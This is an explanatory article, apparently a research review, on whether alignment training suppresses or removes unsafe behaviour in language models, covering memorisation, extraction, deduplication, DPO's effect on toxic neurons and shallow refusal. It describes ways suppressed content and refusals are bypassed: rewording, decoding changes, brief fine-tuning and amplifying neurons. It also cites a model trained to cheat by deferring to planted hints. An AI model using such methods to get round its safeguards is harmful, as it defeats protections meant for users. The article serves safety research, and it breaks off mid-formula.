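# Memorised pretraining text and the return of suppressed unsafe behaviour in aligned language models

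## What does it mean to say that a behaviour is suppressed rather than removed?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their abilities from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text is abusive, and some explains how to do dangerous things, so before release developers train the model a second time to refuse harmful requests. This changes what the model writes, but it is much less clear that it removes what the model learned the first time, since a model that refuses one wording of a request may comply with another. Researchers who doubt that it does describe the unsafe behaviour as suppressed rather than removed. A narrower hypothesis is that the content most likely to return is text that occurred many times in the training data or that the model can recite at length.

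### From next-token prediction to memorised text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

P(passage | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If every token in a 50-token passage has probability 0.5, the whole passage has a probability of about one in a quadrillion. At 0.99 per token, the probability is about 0.6. A model that reproduces 50 tokens of someone's prose word for word must have given nearly every token a probability close to 1.

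Pretraining sets these probabilities. The training program runs through the corpus and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) treat everything a model learns about language and the world at this stage as a by-product of learning to predict the next token. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, and it continues a bad document about as readily as a good one.

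In alignment training, developers turn the base model into an aligned one by giving it examples of good answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding the responses that people or another model prefer. This adjusts the weights learned in pretraining, but no step looks up a document and deletes it. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* that users often continue fine-tuning a model after its release, especially when its weights are public.

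The program writes by choosing a token, appending it and repeating. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, after a setting called temperature has flattened or sharpened them. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1 have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 at temperature 2, and roughly 0.99 and 0.01 at temperature 0.5. Drawing more samples also makes a rare response more likely to appear. A response with a 1% chance per sample has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples. Changes like these, which leave the weights alone, are called decoding perturbations.

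A memorised span is a run of consecutive training tokens that the model can reproduce word for word, and its repetition count is the number of times it occurs in the corpus. Extraction means getting the model to output the span. Under the usual formal definition, from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), a string is extractable with k tokens of context if it follows some k-token prompt in the training data and the model, given that prompt, produces the string under greedy decoding. For example, if the corpus contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with that number, the number is extractable with four tokens of context, counting each word as one token for simplicity. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists several other definitions, some of which allow any prompt.

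A capable model can reproduce text from its training data by guessing well, so a match is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus, continue passages from Wikipedia. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on. The rate was about a quarter of that for comparable passages outside its training data, which it could not have memorised. Only the excess over such a baseline is evidence of memorisation.

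### Telling suppression from removal

A behaviour is suppressed when the model produces it less often but keeps the ability to produce it. It is removed when the model loses that ability, so that eliciting the behaviour is no easier than it would be in a model that never learned it. A suppressed behaviour is reactivated when a change to the prompt, decoding or weights brings it back.

Research on "unlearning", the attempt to make a trained model forget something, already draws this distinction. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates removing the influence of training data from suppressing content in a model's outputs. Its standard for removal is a new model trained from scratch on a corpus that lacks the data. Almost nobody can afford to train a large model this way, but it shows what an unlearned model should be compared with.

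A refusal alone does not show whether a behaviour has been suppressed or removed, because the model may write the same sentence in both cases. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to test whether the behaviour returns when the request is reworded, when the temperature is raised, when many responses are sampled, or after a little further training. The training test should also check whether the behaviour returns sooner than it appears in a model that never had it. This comparison matters most, because with enough training almost any model will learn almost anything.

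Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, made the comparison with a harmless behaviour, writing plot twists, and found that the ability survived training against it. They pretrained small models on children's stories, some with twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them on twists again alongside a control model that had seen none in pretraining. In one condition, both the fine-tuned model and the control started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned model wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. All but one of the percentages in the full results are rounded multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on very few stories.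 The training loss, a measure of prediction error, is better evidence. In the models that had once learned twists, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

A suppressed capability may not survive indefinitely. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French well before step 100, but the language returned at once if French was put back into the training data at that point. Much later in fine-tuning, after the model's internal representations of French had decayed, relearning was markedly harder. The same procedure can therefore suppress a behaviour early on and nearly remove it if continued for long enough. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on innocuous text, so it does not show how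 close ordinary safety training comes to removing a behaviour.

Tests for suppression can mislead, because a prompt can supply the text it is meant to elicit. When Cooper and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 to repeat a passage after the user, it reproduced training text and unfamiliar text at equal rates. Jain's control is useful because retraining on the target content teaches a behaviour as well as revealing it. The same behaviour can also be phrased in different ways. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports experiments that trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to make one phrasing of an unsafe reply less likely. Whether a second phrasing also became less likely depended on the order of the model's earlier training. Where it did not, the experimenters had suppressed only one wording of the behaviour.

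A behaviour's quick return in a test is good evidence that some part of it remained in the model, but if it does not return, the test shows only that this particular prompt or bit of training did not bring it back.

### Four claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis that repeated or long memorised text resurfaces in aligned models bundles together four claims:

- Retention: the aligned model still holds the content it learned in pretraining.
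- Access: some feasible change of prompt, decoding or weights brings that content out.
- Dose: a higher repetition count, or a longer span, makes the content easier to bring out.
- Copying: the unsafe outputs that appear are memorised spans, as opposed to new text composed from general knowledge.

A model can retain information that it no longer outputs. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes small-scale tests on a model whose weights the experimenters had edited to stop it from revealing a planted secret. A probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity) still detected the secret perfectly. Even so, fifty steps of further training on background text from the same domain left the probability of the secret below 0.0026, whereas training on the secret itself brought it back in a single step.

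Cooper and colleagues find an even larger gap in their work on books. For Llama 3.1 70B, a 50-token passage with a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ can still count as memorised, because comparable text from outside the training data is even less probable. In practice, sampling would never produce such a passage.

The dose claim is the distinctive part. *TRACE* (Das, Jain and Chadha, 2025) states it most directly, with a theoretical bound that ties the frequency and length of memorised text to "adversarial reactivation risk". "Length" here could mean the length of the span that a tester supplies as a prompt or of the span that the model produces, and the two can behave quite differently.

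It is doubtful that models copy their unsafe answers from pretraining text, though this is the claim people most readily take for granted. Models are useful because they generalise. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who deletes a telephone number from the training data. A model that has seen many other numbers may still generate it. The same applies to instructions, arguments and insults. If a model composes an unsafe answer from widely available facts, there may be no passage in the training data whose repetitions are worth counting.

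### Text, facts and dispositions

The copying claim rests on a confusion about what a model retains, which may be a text, a fact or a disposition (a tendency to act in a certain way). *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, notes that a model which has memorised a passage stating a fact has also memorised the fact, at least in a low-level form. The converse does not hold, since a model can know that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain without being able to recite any sentence that says so.

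Dispositions are even less like recitation. He et al. trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by choosing a wrong option that a planted hint pointed to. On held-out questions that the model answered correctly without a hint, adding one made it switch to the planted answer 70.3% of the time, up from 26.1% before the training. Supervised fine-tuning on corrected examples cut the rate to 5.9%. The unwanted behaviour clearly decreased, but it would be meaningless to ask how many times the responsible span of text was repeated, because the model had learned to defer to hints.

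Evidence about text, facts or dispositions is often used to support claims about another of the three. On text, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) finds that alignment training hides memorised passages of published books and that further fine-tuning brings many of them back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that models trained to refuse certain questions recover the answers almost completely within a few steps of retraining. The questions come from a benchmark about invented authors, so this is evidence about facts. On dispositions, by contrast, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) finds that continued training on harmless capability data did not return aligned models to their behaviour at the end of pretraining. This result comes from a single training setup, but it is a reason not to infer that a model's old inclinations must be intact because its old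 texts are.

### Refusal and content as separate factors

When a user makes a harmful request, an unsafe output needs two things to happen. The model has to get past refusing, and what it then writes has to be unsafe. If a refusal never contains unsafe content, the probability splits exactly:

P(unsafe output) = P(no refusal) × P(unsafe content given no refusal)

The non-refusal rate is the share of sampled responses to a harmful request that are not refusals. It estimates only the left-hand factor.

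Suppose a bakery trains two models to keep its shortbread recipe secret. The models differ only in how often the recipe occurred in their pretraining text, which was once for the first and a thousand times for the second. (All the numbers here are invented.) Both models refuse 98 of every 100 requests for the recipe. When they do answer, the first writes out the exact recipe 5% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The overall chance of a leak is therefore 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, for the first model and 0.02 × 0.90, or 1.8%, for the second. Repetition made a leak eighteen times more likely, although both models refuse equally often.

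Suppose a customer finds a wording that both models refuse only half the time, and that the wording changes nothing else. The leak rates rise to 2.5% and 45%. A tester who counts leaked recipes will correctly report that the repeated text comes back far more readily under rewording. A tester who counts refusals will correctly find no difference between the models, and only this tester has learned anything about the safeguard.

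The result in this example also depends heavily on copying. If the bakery objected to any workable shortbread recipe, not just its own, the thousand repetitions would hardly matter. Shortbread is butter, sugar and flour, and either model could put together a decent version from general knowledge of baking, so the content factor would be close to 1 for both. Dangerous requests may well resemble this case more than the secret recipe, since the harm usually comes from what the instructions enable rather than their exact wording.

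Heavy repetition of a text might also affect the other factor by weakening the safeguard itself. The text's opening words could become so probable that they compete with the opening words of a refusal. This is consistent with the arithmetic but not predicted by it. Testing it requires varying the number of repetitions and recording refusals and content separately.

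## How do repetition and length affect what a model memorises?

Repetition strongly affects whether a base model can recite a passage. Researchers have measured this effect mostly on ordinary text, such as software licences, code and encyclopaedia articles, and in models without refusal training. Their results therefore concern what a model can write and don't measure how readily it refuses. Length is more complicated, because a longer prompt and a longer output have opposite effects. The number of repetitions is also hard to define.

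### The effect of repetition

The standard measurement comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. The paper tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, on passages from the Pile, the public corpus the models were trained on. Heavily repeated passages are so rare that a random sample would have missed most of them, so the paper grouped passages by repetition count and drew 1,000 from each group, at lengths of up to 500 tokens. It then prompted the model with all but the last 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced those 50 exactly.

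The share of passages extracted rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, from 2 copies up to about 900, so going from 5 copies to 50 adds about as many percentage points as going from 50 to 500. Given a 150-token prompt, the model with 2.7 billion weights reproduced 53.6% of the passages that occurred 100 times. Each tenfold increase in model size also added about 19 percentage points to the share extracted.

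Good guessing explains little of this, because a GPT-2 model trained on different web text completed only about 6% of the same passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. These percentages do not describe the Pile as a whole, because the sample deliberately contained far more repeated text than the Pile does. On passages drawn at random, the largest model reproduced the next 50 tokens about 7% of the time when given 950 tokens of each.

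Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, let models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights write without a prompt, then counted how often 100-character sequences from the training data appeared. A sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. If the models had drawn text at random from their training data, it would have appeared ten times as often. The models still produced every sequence less often than such a random draw would, and they hardly ever produced sequences that occurred only once in the training data.

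Kandpal and colleagues leave this steepness as an open problem. They found curves of nearly the same shape at every sequence length they tried, which is evidence against explaining the steepness by the multiplication of token probabilities. If repetition raises each token's probability from 0.9 to 0.97, a 50-token passage becomes about 42 times as likely. By the same arithmetic, the effect of repetition should be much steeper for long sequences than for short ones. The similar shapes would make more sense if memorisation were close to all-or-nothing, so that repetition mainly raises the chance that the model knows a passage almost perfectly, but this is a conjecture.

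Both experiments relied on the natural repetition of texts on the web, where the most repeated texts tend to be advertisements, licences and other boilerplate. Such texts may also be easier to learn, so some of the memorisation attributed to repetition could be due to the kind of text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) removed this problem by randomly assigning each text to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on an English web corpus, with and without the inserted texts, which included book passages, biographies and benchmark questions. Before inserting anything, they deleted 7,540 documents that matched the planned insertions, so that existing copies would not add to the assigned counts.

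Wei and colleagues confirm that frequency drives memorisation, but also find that the size of the corpus matters. A password that occurs once in a corpus of 100 billion tokens is memorised better than one that occurs once in a corpus of 500 billion. Because the repetition counts were assigned at random, the kind of text cannot explain why frequent passages are memorised better than rare ones. This is the best evidence that repetition causes memorisation, though the larger Hubble corpus is only a thirtieth the size of the one used to train Meta's Llama 3.

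### A longer prompt and a longer output

A longer prompt makes a given passage easier to extract. In the GPT-Neo experiments, the largest model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. Each prompt length was tested on a different set of passages, so part of the increase could reflect the kind of text that repeats in 500-token runs. But the same trend appeared in the random sample, as expected, since 50 tokens of a common legal phrase could continue in many ways, while 450 tokens usually identify a single document.

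Longer prompts do not necessarily bring out more memorised text overall. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested three base models whose training corpora are public: Comma, with 7 billion weights; DFM Decoder, which is Comma after further training on mostly Danish text; and OLMo 3, with 32 billion weights. They generated outputs by sampling each token, searched the whole corpus for matches to each output, and counted the outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text.

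When the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document, between 9.0% and 13.6% of outputs contained such a match. When it was an everyday sentence, less than 1% did. With no prompt, the rate for OLMo 3 rose to 41.4%, and most of the longest matches were coding exercises and other code. Without a prompt, a model will often produce common text, whereas the opening of a randomly chosen document leads it to continue text that it may have memorised less well. A long prompt therefore helps only to extract the particular passage the tester is looking for, and the tester must already have much of that passage.

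Output length works the other way. Because token probabilities multiply, a longer span is harder to produce without a slip. If every token has the same probability, the chance of a complete recitation is as follows:

| Probability per token | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.005 | about 10⁻²³ |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.605 | 0.0066 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.606 |

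A model that gets each token right with probability 0.99 recites a 50-token span more often than not, but a 500-token span less than once in a hundred attempts. To recite ten times as much text with the same reliability, it has to cut its error rate per token to about a tenth of its original value. Repeated sampling can make up for low odds on short spans. At 0.9 per token, about 580 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing a 50-token span at least once, but no feasible number of attempts would produce a 500-token span.

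Predictability varies within real passages. A name or number may be hard to predict even when the rest of the sentence is nearly certain, and one wrong token breaks an exact recitation. Recitation also depends on the decoding method. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it can reproduce a 50-token span even if each token has a probability of only 0.6. Sampling would produce that span less than once in a hundred billion attempts. An extraction rate measured with greedy decoding is therefore a poor guide to how often users would see the text.

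Long outputs are rarer than short ones, but they are much better evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues also ran their ten-token Wikipedia test with 50-token continuations, and OLMo 2 reproduced these for 0.74% of the passages it had trained on, a tenth as many matches as in the ten-token test. Among 5,000 passages that were meant to be new to the model, it reproduced 50 tokens of only one, which turned out to be contaminated with training text. Cooper and colleagues then used the unseen passages to set a threshold for calling a passage memorised, and compared the two lengths at a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. Above that rate, they could attribute memorisation to 2.64% of passages using 50-token continuations and 1.06% using ten-token ones.

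The claim that text "memorised in longer spans" is likelier to return therefore holds for longer prompts, at least when they come from the passage in question, but fails for longer outputs if the per-token probability stays the same. It may well hold for longer outputs in a weaker sense, because a model that can recite 500 tokens of a text must have memorised it very well and will probably recite the first 50 easily. But in that case strong memorisation explains both the length of the recitation and its ease, and the length itself doesn't make the text likelier to return. The same caution applies to the long passages of published books that models recite after fine-tuning.

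### What counts as a repetition?

The number of times a text repeats in a corpus depends on what counts as the same text. Suppose a licence appears on a thousand websites, each with a different company name in the third line. No two copies are identical, so a search for any whole copy finds it only once, even though a model trained on the corpus processes almost every sentence a thousand times.

Cooper and colleagues treat a near-copy of a passage as the passage itself when they decide whether a model has trained on it. Kandpal and colleagues count only exact matches, because they were interested in leaks of exact strings such as social security numbers. Neither choice is wrong, but an exact count will understate a model's exposure to text that circulates in slightly different versions, as much of the text on the web does.

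The repetition count also depends on the length of the text searched for. For each output that contained a long match, Barmina and colleagues looked up both the first 50 tokens of its longest match and the full match. Among Comma's unprompted outputs, the first 50 tokens occurred only once in 18% of cases, while the full match occurred only once in 50%. Extending a span cannot raise its count, since every copy of the longer span contains a copy of the shorter one. Two studies of the same model and corpus may therefore find different relationships between repetition and extraction if one counts copies of 50-token spans and the other counts copies of whole paragraphs.

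Text can also repeat within itself. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* includes tests of T5, a family of Google models that learn to fill in missing tokens. T5 memorised a larger share of the passages that occurred 138 to 158 times than of those that occurred 159 to 196 times, and the difference was too large to be chance. It arose from the content of the passages rather than their repetition counts, because most of the passages in the less frequent group consisted of blank space, which is easy to fill in with more blank space.

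Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to study this factor directly in *Beyond Frequency*. They tested Pythia, a family of eight models trained on the Pile, on about 10,000 passages, and classified each passage by its redundancy, meaning how easily some of its tokens can be predicted from the others. They report that about 79% of the memorised passages were low in redundancy. Taken at face value, this means that models more readily memorise dense and unusual text, and that blank space is an exception.

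Zhang and colleagues' finding that less redundant passages are more memorable is doubtful. Their printed formula for redundancy can only give values between 1 and 2, yet the averages they report are between 4.0 and 4.45. The formula's result also rises as text becomes less predictable, when it should fall. The reported averages would be normal for the entropy of a 32-token passage, a measure of unpredictability that cannot exceed 5 bits at that length. If they are entropies, the "low-redundancy" passages are the repetitive ones and the finding is backwards. The abstract also contradicts the body of the paper, concluding that more redundant content is more memorable.

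Zhang and colleagues also argue that repetition matters little for text that a model has already memorised. Among memorised passages, the overlap between the model's output and the original rose only from 0.95 to 0.99 as the repetition count went from 0 to 60. But they had selected those passages for their high overlap, which left almost no room for an increase. The comparison therefore does not weaken the case that repetition causes memorisation in the first place.

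### Passages that occur once

Models can memorise text that is not repeated in the training corpus, so a list of repeated texts would not cover everything the hypothesis gives developers reason to worry about. Barmina and colleagues grouped their results by how often each 100-token passage (the 50-token prompt and its true continuation) occurred in the training corpus. The table gives the share of outputs that reproduced the continuation exactly, with the number of passages in brackets.

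| Model and corpus | 1 copy | 2–9 copies | 10 or more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 0.9% (938) | 1.1% (36) | 48.5% (26) |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 0.8% (938) | 0.6% (36) | 45.0% (26) |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 0.6% (941) | 4.4% (57) | 100% (2) |
| OLMo 3, Dolma 3 | 0.2% (86) | 0.9% (703) | 2.8% (211) |

Repetition has a large effect in Comma's results, although the figure for ten or more copies comes from only 26 passages. Comma recited only 0.9% of the passages that occurred once, but these made up 938 of the 1,000 passages, so they account for about two-fifths of its successful recitations. A developer who dealt only with the heavily repeated passages would miss these passages.

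Comma also reproduced text that occurs only once in the corpus when it was given no prompt. A match of at least 50 tokens with such text appeared in 6.6% of its unprompted outputs, compared with 5.1% of its outputs when it was prompted with the opening of a training document.

These results don't show that the models memorised the passages after seeing them once. Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens from a corpus of about 464 billion, so it must have gone through the average passage more than four times. Some of the passages with a single exact copy probably have near-copies elsewhere, since much of what the models recited came from templates. Others may be easy to guess. In the GPT-Neo experiments, the rare passages that the largest model reproduced tended to be easy to guess, and Barmina and colleagues did not compare their 50-token matches with a matched set of unseen text. Cooper's results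 suggest that lucky guesses of this length are very rare on Wikipedia, but they could be more common in templated web pages and code.

Models can also fail to recite passages that occur many times in their training data. The largest GPT-Neo model failed to reproduce exactly some passages that occur thousands of times in the Pile, often because it got an unimportant character wrong. For passages with at least ten copies in OLMo 3's corpus, fewer than 3% of the model's outputs were exact. OLMo 3 is more than four times the size of Comma, which should have made it better at reciting, but its corpus is about thirteen times as large as Comma's.

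### What deduplication can and cannot do

Deduplication removes repeated text from a corpus before training. It takes fewer resources than most safety measures and does not seem to make models worse. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that models trained on deduplicated data predict text as well as models trained on the original data, and sometimes better, despite having less training data.

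Deduplication also reduces recitation. Two 1.5-billion-weight models from that work were later tested in both of the 2022 studies. One had trained on C4, a large web corpus, and the other on a version of C4 with repeated strings of 50 or more tokens removed. Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from each and found about 20 times less training text in the output of the model trained on deduplicated data. The benefit was smaller in the prompted test, where the extraction rate for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus fell from 3.6% to 1.2%.

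In the prompted test, deduplication showed no benefit for passages with more than about 100 copies. The experimenters suggest that it had missed near-copies, which is plausible, since a text that occurs hundreds of times is likely to exist in many versions. They did not check this by counting the remaining near-copies. If they are right, deduplication is least reliable for the most widespread texts, where it is most needed.

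OPT is a family of models that Meta trained on deduplicated data. An OPT model with 66 billion weights memorised less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million. Deduplication may be responsible, but the OPT corpus also overlaps only partly with the Pile, and a model cannot memorise text it was not trained on. The experimenters did not have access to the OPT corpus, so they could not separate the two explanations.

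Even perfect deduplication would leave one copy of everything. This is a reasonable compromise for privacy, where the main worry is that a model will recite a particular string, because models rarely recite strings that appear only once in their training data. Deduplication does much less to stop a model from learning something that many people have explained in their own words. It would keep a thousand differently worded explanations of the same dangerous procedure, and a model trained on all of them can learn the procedure without memorising any one of them.

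### Absolute count or share of the corpus?

How strongly a model memorises a repeated passage depends partly on how much other text is in the corpus. The Hubble models memorised a passage less strongly when the same number of copies appeared in a larger corpus. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive text with more data.

Predicting memorisation requires both a passage's share of the corpus and the number of times the model sees it during training. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes over the corpus roughly tripled how often a model regenerated training sequences, at nearly every repetition count. The extra passes left each passage's share unchanged but increased the number of times the model saw it, along with the total amount of training.

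The Hubble design allows a sharper test of whether memorisation depends on a passage's share of the training data or on its absolute number of copies. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is about one per 6 billion tokens, and 64 copies in 500 billion is about one per 8 billion. The model trained on 64 copies should therefore have memorised the passage slightly less well than the model trained on 16 if share is decisive, but much better if absolute count is.

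Wei and colleagues also trained six further models with the inserted texts confined to different phases of pretraining, and found that a model can forget a text it stops encountering. This may partly explain why dilution works, since more text between copies gives the model more opportunity to forget. Forgetting can be slow, however, when some of the old data stays in the mix. DFM Decoder is Comma trained on another 30 billion tokens, a third of them from Comma's original corpus. When given the opening of a training document, Comma produced a long match to that corpus in 13.6% of its outputs, and DFM Decoder still did so in 11.4%.

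A useful measure of exposure would therefore count near-copies as well as exact ones, multiply by the number of passes, and account for the size of the corpus and when in training the text appeared. Few developers publish enough about their data for outsiders to calculate this. Diluting individual passages may also leave the overall share of unsafe text unchanged. When a developer doubles a corpus by adding more of the web, each old passage makes up half as much of the total, but the new pages contain abuse and dangerous instructions too. Dilution also may not weaken a learned behaviour in the way that it weakens recitation. Experiments with a fixed number of poisoned documents address that question more directly.

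## What does alignment training change inside a model?

In the models researchers have examined, alignment training changes the weights very little. It leaves in place most of what the model uses to produce unsafe text, and mainly changes how often the model uses it. The evidence comes from the weights, activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes a text) and the probabilities of output tokens. This is good evidence that unwanted abilities survive alignment training, but much weaker evidence about when they will return. Only one of the experiments compares texts that were repeated different numbers of times.

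### Toxic vectors under preference training

A language model processes text in layers. A list of numbers called the residual stream carries the results from each layer to the next, and neurons in every layer add to it. Each neuron has a key vector k, which determines what it responds to, and a value vector v, which it adds to the stream:

neuron's contribution = σ(x · k) × v

Here x is the residual stream, and σ is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. Each value vector makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely.

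Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the value vectors that promote abusive language in GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons. They trained a probe to separate toxic from non-toxic online comments using the model's last-layer activations, and it was right 94% of the time. The probe is a direction in the model's internal space, so they chose the 128 value vectors closest to it in direction. The tokens these vectors promoted most were largely swear words and insults. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, subtracting one of the vectors while the model generated text lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

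Lee and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alignment method that uses pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. Training minimises this quantity:

loss = −log S(β × [log P(preferred)/P₀(preferred) − log P(rejected)/P₀(rejected)])

P is the model in training, P₀ is a frozen copy of the original, β is a constant, and S maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred text more strongly than the original did. After training on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, the toxicity score had fallen to 0.208.

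Training had hardly changed the weights. Every set, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means an identical direction. Small changes in earlier layers had added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, which now matched the toxic neurons' keys less closely and so activated those neurons less. Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten to check that the toxic vectors still worked. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before training, with no loss of fluency.

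They describe DPO as steering the model around the regions where toxic neurons activate, and the multiplication as enlarging those regions. This explanation is doubtful because they define a neuron's region as wherever σ(x · k) is positive, and multiplying k by ten cannot change the sign of x · k. Their formula does leave out a constant that real neurons add, so the regions may have grown somewhat. Probably the neurons were still active on many prompts, but more weakly, and the multiplication amplified them. In either case, the value vectors had kept their effect. It would help to know how the same multiplication affects the original GPT-2, since a large enough boost might overpower the training without undoing it.

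The claim that DPO works mainly by suppressing toxic neurons has held up less well. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each pre-DPO model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activations and measured how far toxicity fell. They then did the same with every neuron whose contribution had become less toxic after DPO.

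| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Changing 256 toxic neurons | Share of DPO's effect | Changing all neurons that became less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

Most of the reduction in toxicity came from tiny shifts spread across the network. Yang and colleagues sort the responsible neurons into four groups, by whether the neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. They emphasise that the four groups together reproduce DPO's effect. This is not very surprising, because the groups contain every neuron that shifted in the direction that reduces toxicity, which is more than half of the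 total. It is more informative that the most toxic neurons account for so little of the reduction.

The two papers are compatible, because amplifying seven neurons can make a model abusive even if DPO had lowered its toxicity by other means. The amplification shows that the toxic vectors survived DPO, but not how DPO lowered toxicity.

Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful abilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disturbances anywhere in the model might bring them back. They may be right, but the same data could support the opposite conclusion. If the protection depends on a hundred thousand small shifts, disturbing a few of them should not matter much. Settling this would require disturbing models by known amounts and recording when toxicity returns.

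### Wrappers around old abilities

In very small models, fine-tuning sometimes makes a much more local change. Jain and colleagues, who ran the experiment on stories with plot twists, also pretrained a small model to count letters in artificial strings, mostly the letter a, which let them control exactly what it learned. They then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, each string had one more b than a, so the model could get every answer right by counting a, as before, and adding one.

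Jain and colleagues call this kind of small addition to an existing ability a wrapper. When fine-tuning used a low learning rate, so that each step changed the weights only slightly, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a. They could also still read the number of a's from the model's activations with a probe. They found the same pattern in a model whose weights they had compiled from a counting program. After gentle fine-tuning to count b, it still attended to a.

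Retraining brought the old ability back quickly. The model relearned to count *a* within 100 to 1,000 steps if *b* had been fairly common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 if *b* had been rare. A control model, which had learned to count *b* but not *a*, took 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate.

These figures fit poorly with a simple claim that more practice in pretraining makes an ability return faster. When b was rare, a made up 99.9% of the counting examples in pretraining, compared with 50% to 90% in the other conditions, yet the ability to count a was slowest to return. The experiment did not test repetition alone, because changing the mix of letters also changed how the model learned to count b. But it does show that frequency in pretraining can matter less than what fine-tuning does with the old ability.

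The wrapper result also has limits. At a higher learning rate, and without the shortcut in the data, fine-tuning did alter how the compiled model worked. A wrapper also does not have to be local, since DPO spread its changes over most of the network. Lee and colleagues conjecture that DPO's penalty for deviating from the original model explains this difference.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied refusal more directly. They built artificial instructions that paired an operation with a subject, so the same operation could be safe with one subject and unsafe with another. They then trained small models to give an empty response to the unsafe combinations, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning. Each method made a small change to the weights that pushed unsafe inputs towards a layer's null space, the set of inputs that the layer's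 weights turn into zero. The change had little effect on safe inputs.

This kind of safeguard depends on the model detecting unsafe inputs. Adversarial inputs produced activations that resembled those of safe inputs, so the change in the weights had little effect and the model carried out the instruction. Similar tests on Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and their chat versions supported this account. It explains how a reworded request could reach an ability that alignment training left intact, without assuming that the model has memorised anything.

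### How deep into a response does alignment reach?

Refusing offers a shortcut of its own, because a model that begins with an apology will rarely go on to give dangerous instructions. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested whether alignment training exploits it. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and gave an aligned model and its base model the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer. They then compared the two models' probabilities for token k, using a measure called the KL divergence:

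D(k) = Σ P_aligned(v) × log [P_aligned(v) / P_base(v)]

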